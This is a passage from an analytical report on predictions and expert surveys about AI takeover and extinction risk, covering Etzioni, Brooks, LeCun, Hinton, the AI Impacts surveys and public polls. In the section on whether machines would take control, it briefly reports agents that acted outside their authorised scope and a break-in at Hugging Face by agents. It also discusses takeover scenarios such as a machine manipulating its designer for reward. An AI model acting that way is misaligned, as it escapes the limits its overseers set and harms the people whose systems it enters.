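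His report led Britain's academic establishment, including its funders, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. A denial that influential can help make itself true, at least in one country, by cutting funding for the research that might have proved it wrong.

### Etzioni's poll of AI fellows

By 2016 few researchers said machines would never reach human ability, and the argument had moved to how soon they might. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll that year to show that experts weren't worried about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked only one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

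Of the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who were asked when they expected superintelligence, 80 (41 percent) replied. Fellowship is an honour for people with long and significant careers in the field. None expected superintelligence within ten years. Six (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) never.

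All 80 respondents were right that superintelligence would not arrive in the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. The six who expected it in 10 to 25 years have until 2041. The 54 who expected it later will be wrong if it comes before then, and the 20 who said "never" will be wrong if it ever comes.

Etzioni drew a much broader conclusion than the answers support. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted Russell among those who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In an earlier survey of the most-cited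 AI researchers by Bostrom, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effects of human-level machines would be bad on balance or catastrophic.

The question was also weak because it asked for a date but not a probability. A fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years could honestly have ticked "more than 25 years" and still have been worried.

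Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good warning against certainty, but it is hardly typical, because people rarely retell denials that turned out to be right. In reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said of his remaining differences with Dafoe and Russell that "time will tell".

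### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the few sceptics who put dates on their forecasts. Before giving any dates, he published an essay on seven errors that he thought people made in predicting AI (Brooks, 2017). He thought human-level machines were possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many other commentators claimed.

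One error Brooks describes is to assume that a trend will continue because it has been exponential. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but Apple's best phone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once people could carry their whole music collection. Another error is to assume that a machine that can do one task has the wider competence a person would need for it. Someone who can label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" also knows whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but Brooks wrote that the image-labelling systems of the time had no chance of answering that.

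Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so Brooks's example is out of date, although the warning behind it is still useful. His example about computer code is out of date too. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he used this to show how far machines were from improving themselves. By mid-2025 the best AI system was fixing about three-quarters of the real software bugs in a standard test. Brooks hadn't said when machines would learn to program, so strictly he didn't make a forecast that failed, but anyone who relied on the essay would have been badly surprised.

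His dated predictions began on 1 January 2018, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than", which makes them denials with an expiry date. These are some of the ones about AI and robots:

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | When | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts language models as a success |
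| A talking agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | He says he was too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Wrong on a plain reading, though he leaves it open |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | He has already marked it as right |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration by mid-2026 |
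| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He has a strong case on robots. He sees little improvement over four decades in the robot hands in general use, apart from better suction grippers, and says that the humanoid robots in promotional videos fall over, can't get up unaided and are unsafe to stand near.

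Brooks marks some of his other predictions leniently. He counts language models as the successor to deep learning that he predicted, but his own account of how they work makes clear that they are a form of deep learning. He admits that he had no idea the successor would be language models. It is less clear whether he is too lenient about driverless taxis. Waymo, Google's sister company, had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities by August 2025, with nobody at the wheel, but people at a control centre advise the cars when they get stuck. During a San Francisco power cut that December, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dead traffic lights that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks reasonably says that this isn't what companies had promised. Still, a passenger can hail a car with no driver and ride across a major city, which he had said wouldn't happen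 before 2032.

Brooks's latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, settled seven more predictions early and counted 19 still open. He got one of the seven wrong, having expected space companies to be flying tourists more than once a week by 2026. He also made the test stricter for his forecast that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 big American cities before 2028, by agreeing to count cars with remote human help. He still expects that forecast to be right.

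### LeCun and the odds for 2043

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. But he maintains that large language models won't get them there, because they learn from text rather than from the physical world. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of systems he favours. Like Dreyfus, he rules out a method rather than the goal. The dispute will be hard to settle, because if a human-level machine turns out to be a language model with a camera, a memory and a simulator attached, both sides will claim to have been right.

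One of LeCun's examples has already proved wrong. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. That doesn't refute his general view, since describing a push is much easier than building a robot that can clear the table.

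The boldest number comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the others it depends on had happened:

- people invent the algorithms (60 percent)
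- the machines learn faster than humans do (40)
- running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person (16)
- cheap, good robots are available in large numbers (60)
- production of chips and electricity grows enough (46)
- nothing derails progress, whether regulation (70), delay caused by AI itself (90), war (70), a pandemic (90) or a depression (95)

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 0.4 percent. The judges of the contest the paper was written for had given between about 10 and 45 percent.

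Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Even if every step had an 80 percent chance, the total would be only 11 percent. The method is sound if every step is necessary and each estimate assumes success in the earlier ones, but such estimates are hard to make. A world in which the first five steps had succeeded would be so different from 2023 that nobody has much basis for putting the risk of derailment by war at 30 percent.

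Their estimate of 0.4 percent also depends heavily on their definition. Leaving out the steps about cost and robots, while keeping their other numbers, raises it to about 4 percent. A machine could be dangerous without being cheap or having a body. They write that cost hardly matters if a superintelligence needs to perform some lethal feat only once, and both accept that AGI is a potential threat to humanity's existence. So the 0.4 percent is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover by 2043.

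The forecast is open for another 17 years. Its Brier score will be 0.000016 if it is right and 0.99, almost the worst possible, if it is wrong. Developments in robotics have so far given no reason to revise it, but software has advanced quickly since it was written.

### Would capable machines ever take control?

Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, made the most quoted dismissal in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng thought the problem was too distant to work on, but he allowed that there might be killer robots in the far future, though people often treat his remark as a denial that machines could take over. Russell has answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering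 what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits 2026 better, because several companies are now openly trying to build human-level machines, though Ng's was more defensible in 2015.

In an earlier Robohub article, *artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In the 2017 essay he argued that the danger was remote and the fear of it confused. He used the standard example of a machine that turns everything within reach into paper clips because its only goal is to make more of them. A program clever enough to outwit human society, he wrote, would have to understand the problems it was causing for people, so nobody would ever face one that lacked this understanding.

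This argument confuses understanding what people want with caring about it. A burglar understands that the owner wants to keep the television, but steals it anyway. Dafoe and Russell see the risk in a system that is better at pursuing its objectives than people were at specifying them. Such a system could do harm without malice or ignorance. Brooks also observed that people lived safely alongside horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, but horses never came close to outthinking people.

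LeCun has a better argument, which is that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He says people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can give machines other goals and built-in limits. McCarthy had made much the same point in 1972. The argument refutes the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power, but it doesn't rule out McCarthy's own counterexample, a machine that controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. LeCun also assumes that engineers will get the goals and limits right.

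Many of these denials rest on an older assurance that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Arthur Samuel based his refutation of Wiener on it. The assurance is comforting only if it also means that the machine does what its owners want, and Turing had already pointed out that people may not foresee where their orders will lead. Neural networks make this even harder to foresee, because nobody writes the rules they follow. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the results score well, and then give the finished system instructions in ordinary language.

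In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside the scope the laboratories had authorised. Samuel's assurance was reassuring only if it meant that machines would stay within the limits people set, and these agents did not. A defender of Samuel could reply that the agents were still pursuing goals people had given them. That is probably true of much of what they did, but Wiener's war-game machine was also pursuing a goal people had given it.

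None of this was a takeover, since the laboratories could still shut the agents down. The disclosures are evidence against the claim that disobedience is impossible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable machine would try to take power, or would succeed.

They also fit a prediction Brooks made. He argued that people wouldn't wake up one day to an evil superintelligence, because long before that they would have to deal with grumpy and annoying machines, then belligerent ones, and would change both the machines and the world along the way. As he expected, machines have started to misbehave while they are still easy to stop. But his optimism is justified only if people also correct the faults faster than they make the machines more capable, and he gave no reason to think that companies racing each other would do so.

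## How likely have experts said a takeover is?

In large surveys since 2016, the typical AI researcher has usually put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 percent. The averages are well above that because a minority of researchers give much higher numbers. These figures are not quite probabilities of takeover, since the questions were mostly about extinction or "extremely bad" outcomes. Respondents to the 1972 poll were asked about takeover by name, but their answers were reported in words such as "substantial" rather than as numbers.

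### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of people interested in AI. They report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that 170 of the 549 recipients, or 31 percent, replied.

Respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. They then estimated how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

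| Group | Replies | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 18% |

Respondents also gave an average of 13 percent to "on balance bad", so Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, supplied 115 of the 170 replies and averaged about 22 percent for catastrophe, while the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7 percent. The most-cited authors were few enough that one person switching from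 0 to 100 percent would have raised their average by more than three points.

The groups roughly agreed on when the machines would arrive. The median date for an even chance was 2040 among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among the most-cited authors. They disagreed more about what would happen next. The conference group gave a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within another 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave 50 percent. The conference group was also more worried about the result, which makes sense given that they thought this outcome more likely.

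### The AI Impacts surveys

Later surveys were larger and didn't rely on the organisers' own conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys by the project, all of people who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | What they put a probability on | Median |
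|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | "Extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same as in 2016 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

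Not everyone answered every question. In 2019, for example, 373 people answered the question about long-run effects, including some from the 2016 survey whom Zhang and colleagues had contacted again.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, used five outcomes much like Müller and Bostrom's, and gave human extinction as an example of the worst. But its definition of the machines was stricter, requiring them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 survey required them only to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. That might explain some of the difference between 5 and 2 percent, though a three-point gap between two samples is small.

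In 2022 the median was again 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and a quarter gave it zero. That year AI Impacts also added a more direct question, which asked how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Most of the figures now in the news come from this question.

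AI Impacts wrote to authors from six venues for its 2023 survey, instead of two, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as almost identical to the earlier ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many of these respondents were optimists overall. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also report that 59 percent of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

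AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the direct question was 10 percent, twice the previous year's. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

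Although the median doubled, researchers probably became only somewhat more worried. The average rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to give round numbers, so the median is usually 5 or 10 rather than something in between. In 2023 it was 5, so fewer than half of those who answered the direct question gave 10 percent or more. If that share was just under half, a few people in every hundred moving from 5 to 10 would have been enough to double the median.

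The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. Respondents answered more than a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their answers can't reflect any effect the break-in had on their views.

### Why the average is three times the median

The 2023 survey's direct question produced a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent from the same 1,321 people. Both are correct. Suppose that ten researchers give these answers:

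0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent

The median is 5, because half of the answers are at or below it and half are at or above it. The average is 16.4, and the last two people's answers account for 12 points of that. No answer can be far enough below the median to offset theirs, because answers can't go below zero. If the person who said 80 had said 30, the average would fall by five points and the median wouldn't change.

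So "the typical researcher says 5 percent" and "researchers say 16 percent on average" describe the same sample, and a writer can pick whichever suits the argument. The median better describes an ordinary researcher. The average reflects the people who are very worried, which matters if they know something the others don't, but it also gives a lot of weight to anyone who carelessly answers with a large number. Neither is the probability the field would agree on after discussion, because the AI Impacts surveys, unlike the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, don't have respondents argue with each other before they answer.

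Comparing means with medians can suggest a trend that isn't there. Müller and Bostrom published means for their question about outcomes, while the 2016 survey's table gives medians. Someone who compared 18 percent from the first with 5 percent from the second might conclude that experts had become less worried, but much of the difference could come from using different measures and surveying different groups.

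### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys inadvertently show that people don't hold precise probabilities in their heads. One version of the direct question asked about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment in any way. Another asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which also includes other cases, such as a war in which people use AI to kill everyone. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the one about control.

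Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. But their answers most likely differed because describing a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The version about control is also the closest to takeover, so wording seems to matter most for the question most relevant to this report.

Adding a deadline made much less difference. In 2023 AI Impacts introduced a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5 percent, the same as with no deadline. Some respondents may have thought that if AI hadn't destroyed humanity within a century, it never would. Others may have been inclined to answer "about 5 percent" whatever the period.

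Answers should also depend on whether the question assumes that human-level machines will exist. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume this, whereas the direct question leaves it open. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that people ever build such machines, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 20 percent to a conditional question and about 10 percent to an unconditional one.

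An expert's estimate of the chance of "doom" can change a lot depending on which outcome the word refers to. In April 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent. He put the chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then, in one way or another, at 46 percent.

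Experts give much higher probabilities when catastrophe is defined more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a very bad cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without threatening human control.

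The surveys could also miss some takeovers. If machines gained lasting control and treated people well, a respondent might not call the outcome "extremely bad" or consider the disempowerment as severe as extinction. Other respondents might count a human dictator who used AI to rule the world, so no fixed adjustment can turn the 5 or 10 percent into a probability of takeover.

### Who answers

In the 2024 survey, nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. About half of those who did gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If everyone invited had replied, the share giving at least 10 percent could have been anywhere from about 5 percent, if all the nonrespondents gave lower probabilities, to about 95 percent, if none did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the thousands of replies don't rule them out, because a larger sample doesn't fix a bias in who responds.

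Some evidence suggests that the bias is modest. Zhang and colleagues compared people who replied in 2019 with people who didn't and saw no worrying level of response bias overall, although those who replied were more likely to work at universities and had somewhat less influential publication records. The researchers couldn't compare the two groups' opinions, though, and a person who has thought a lot about AI risk may be keener to fill in a survey about it.

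Self-selection can produce much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an evening event at Harvard on AI and human extinction answered a version of the direct question before it began. Their average was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. They weren't a sample of experts, and the question differed slightly, but they had all chosen to attend.

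Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different objection to the 2023 survey. It discussed effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat, and critics who think this distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. That complaint about priorities is reasonable, but it would undermine the survey's numbers only if the organisers' interests had affected the questions or the choice of people to invite. The effect of the control wording shows that the wording of questions needs checking, but AI Impacts published the results for each version.

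Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Some of the most alarmed people in the field work at those companies or used to, so in this respect the sample may lean towards less alarmed researchers.

### Hinton's changing estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, is the best-known expert to have become more worried. He was already gloomy in a 2015 New Yorker article, although people often describe him as a scientist who discovered late in life that his work was dangerous. In the article, he doubted that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones and expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but he thought human-level machines would come "no sooner than 2070".

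When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had seen how well large language models worked, and had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of one model can share what each has learned.

A forecast with a deadline can rise greatly just because the forecaster expects human-level machines sooner. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such machines will arrive within 30 years and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that they will destroy humanity within that time. The total risk over 30 years is 4 percent. If the chance of arrival rises to 80 percent, the total risk rises to 16 percent, even though the person thinks the machines are no more dangerous than before.

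Hinton's published estimates have changed less than newspapers have reported. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe. "Not really, 10 to 20," he replied, and newspapers reported that he now thought human extinction within 30 years was more likely. In 2025 he again gave 10 to 20 percent, this time for machines taking over. He probably didn't work out separate probabilities for the two outcomes and find them equal.

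Earlier in 2024, he had said that he personally put the risk above 50 percent, but lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent after taking account of other people's opinions. Giving weight to people who disagree is sensible, but it makes his public estimate less useful as independent evidence. If every expert moves towards the others before answering, they will seem to agree more than they do, and anyone who treats their estimates as separate opinions will count the same opinion several times.

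### Other people's numbers in 2026

Individual estimates became more common in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. It reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

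The gap between those two estimates is wider than it looks because they cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over a decade would be about 1 percent a year, and 70 percent over three years would be about 33 percent a year. But Williams's figure assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was a 50 percent chance of one or the other, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 percent.

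In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He gives no condition or deadline.

Irving also appears in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, another participant, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high. He is right that this would be an absurd risk to accept in any other industry. But Palisade found its participants through its own contacts, and admits that they aren't representative and include disproportionately many people from safety teams. Their estimates show that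 serious people inside the companies are very worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

Christiano has also changed how he describes the risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no probability this time, unlike in 2023, when he gave one for takeover but no calendar date. He clearly thinks the danger is closer, but we can't tell from the two statements whether he thinks it is more likely to happen in the end.

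### The joint statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

The statement is one sentence long and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both honestly sign it, since even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is reason enough to act. That is probably why so many people could sign. The statement shows that concern about extinction had become respectable among leading researchers, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

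In a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues describe how automated AI research might lead to a terrible outcome, and what might prevent that. Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic were among those who wrote the paper.

The 2026 paper is easier to test than the 2023 statement, because researchers can measure whether automation is speeding up AI research but can't measure a global priority. That doesn't make its forecast more certain, since most of the paper is about what would follow if automation went far enough. The two documents also aren't independent, because some of the same people put their names to both.

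### More worried, but still divided

The surveys suggest that researchers have become moderately more worried and now expect advanced AI much sooner. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results of a vote at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, where 41 percent of 123 people thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41 percent thought it would take more than 50 years. In AI Impacts' surveys, according to Portfolio, the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 12 years closer but the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5 percent.

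Researchers show little sign of having become more certain. In 2016, 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, 21 percent thought it about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Asked in 2024 which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Support for "much slower" grew from 5 to 9 percent.

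Part of the disagreement is between researchers at companies and those at universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading laboratories. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems. They also work among people who believe that such systems are about to change the world, and may have joined because they already believed it. But where people work can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

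Researchers who take the risk seriously don't necessarily worry about it most. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That is compatible with a median of 10 percent, because a person can think there is a one in ten chance of disaster some day and still worry more about what AI is doing this year.

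A newer but much smaller poll suggests that the concern has become more immediate. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5 percent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. The respondents rated plausibility and didn't estimate probabilities, and the poll came a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was in the news almost every day.

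Closer agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the direct question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included articles about the surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence that the estimate is right.

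## Has the public expected robots to take over?

Little is known about whether the public has expected a machine takeover, because pollsters have rarely asked. Since 2015, pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether they worry that AI could end the human race. Until the spring of 2026, 37 to 55 percent usually said yes. Far fewer put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, and many more expected it to destroy jobs.

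### The robot that shot its inventor

In September 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot called Alpha had shot Harry May, the London inventor who built it. In Slate's (2011) retelling, May put a hand in front of his face at the last moment and the gun went off. Many papers quoted him as saying he had long expected the robot to attack him. A local Louisiana paper printed an editorial called "Our Dread of Robots", which Gizmodo has reprinted. Its writer thought people now shuddered at steel monsters instead of ghosts, because a body without a soul was more horrifying than a soul without a body, and easier to believe in.

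The shooting almost certainly didn't happen like that. Gizmodo found a much less dramatic account in a single newspaper, from Ogden, Utah, in which the gun went off while May was loading it and burned his hand. Even that paper's headline was "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented". Alpha also couldn't have attacked anyone by itself. *Alpha* (2013), a web page on the history of robots, classes it as a stage robot that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated. Time's *Science* reports that when May showed it at Macy's in New York in 1934, it had a revolver in its hand and its feet were bolted to the floor.

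May did little to calm people. In King Country Chronicle's *Shot by Robot* (1932), a report from New Zealand, he said his only explanation for the shot was that someone in the audience might have said something that affected the mechanism. He said he would continue the demonstrations because stopping would make it look as if Alpha "had become my master". May was a showman, and the idea that his robot might turn on him probably helped his business.

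The episode is evidence of what editors would print, but not of how many readers believed it. Gizmodo Australia suggests that people believed such stories because robots stood for runaway automation, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment by the end of the Depression. But someone could blame automation for unemployment without expecting robots to take over.

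### Tools and thinking machines

IBM sponsored one of the first surveys of attitudes to computers in 1963, and Robert S. Lee published the results in 1970. He found two views, which *A survey of attitudes toward computers* quotes as "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines". Someone could hold both, glad that a computer worked out the payroll but uneasy that it seemed to think. Neither view is a forecast, since a person can be in awe of a machine without expecting it to take control.

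In 1971 AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, ran a national survey with Time magazine. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) is probably about this survey, and its title is a fair summary of most polls from the period. Four years later Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, asked 843 people similar questions and published the answers as *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Ninety-two percent of the adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, which the magazine called virtually the same result as in 1971. A person might agree just because a computer printed their electricity bill, and not out of fear. Young people felt more threatened than adults did. Only 57 percent of them thought computers were best suited to dull, repetitive work, compared with 80 percent of adults,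 so they may have felt threatened because they expected computers to do more.

Privacy was a bigger worry. Around 1980 the pollster Louis Harris found that 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved life, while slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, the early survey that came closest to the subject of takeover, reports that Australians felt disquiet about "the control computers could exercise over their lives". Even this is ambiguous, because it could also describe control by people who use computers, such as a government that keeps files on everyone.

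About half of the computer scientists polled in 1972 called the risk of takeover negligible. None of these surveys of the public seems to have asked the same question, so their results can't be compared with that poll's.

### The same question, years apart

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. One of the longest comparisons begins in 1987, when the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do more harm or more good. According to Monmouth University, which later reused the question, 39 percent said more harm and 20 percent said more good. In January 2023, the share expecting more harm was almost the same, at 41 percent, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 9 percent, according to AI Impacts.

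Monmouth also asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. In 2015, 44 percent were at least somewhat worried and 55 percent were not. Monmouth University (2023) found that 55 percent were worried. Over the same eight years, the share who thought such machines would hurt jobs and the economy stayed about the same, at 73 percent in the second poll. ChatGPT came out two months before that poll and may explain part of the rise in worry about human existence, but two polls are too few to tell when the rise happened.

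YouGov asks more bluntly how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, it found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June, according to YouGov (2025), and 45 percent in early April 2026, according to YouGov's *Survey* (2026). After three years of rapid progress in AI, the share was almost the same as at the start.

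Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on this issue since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 percent to 44 percent.

### Worried about it, or expecting it?

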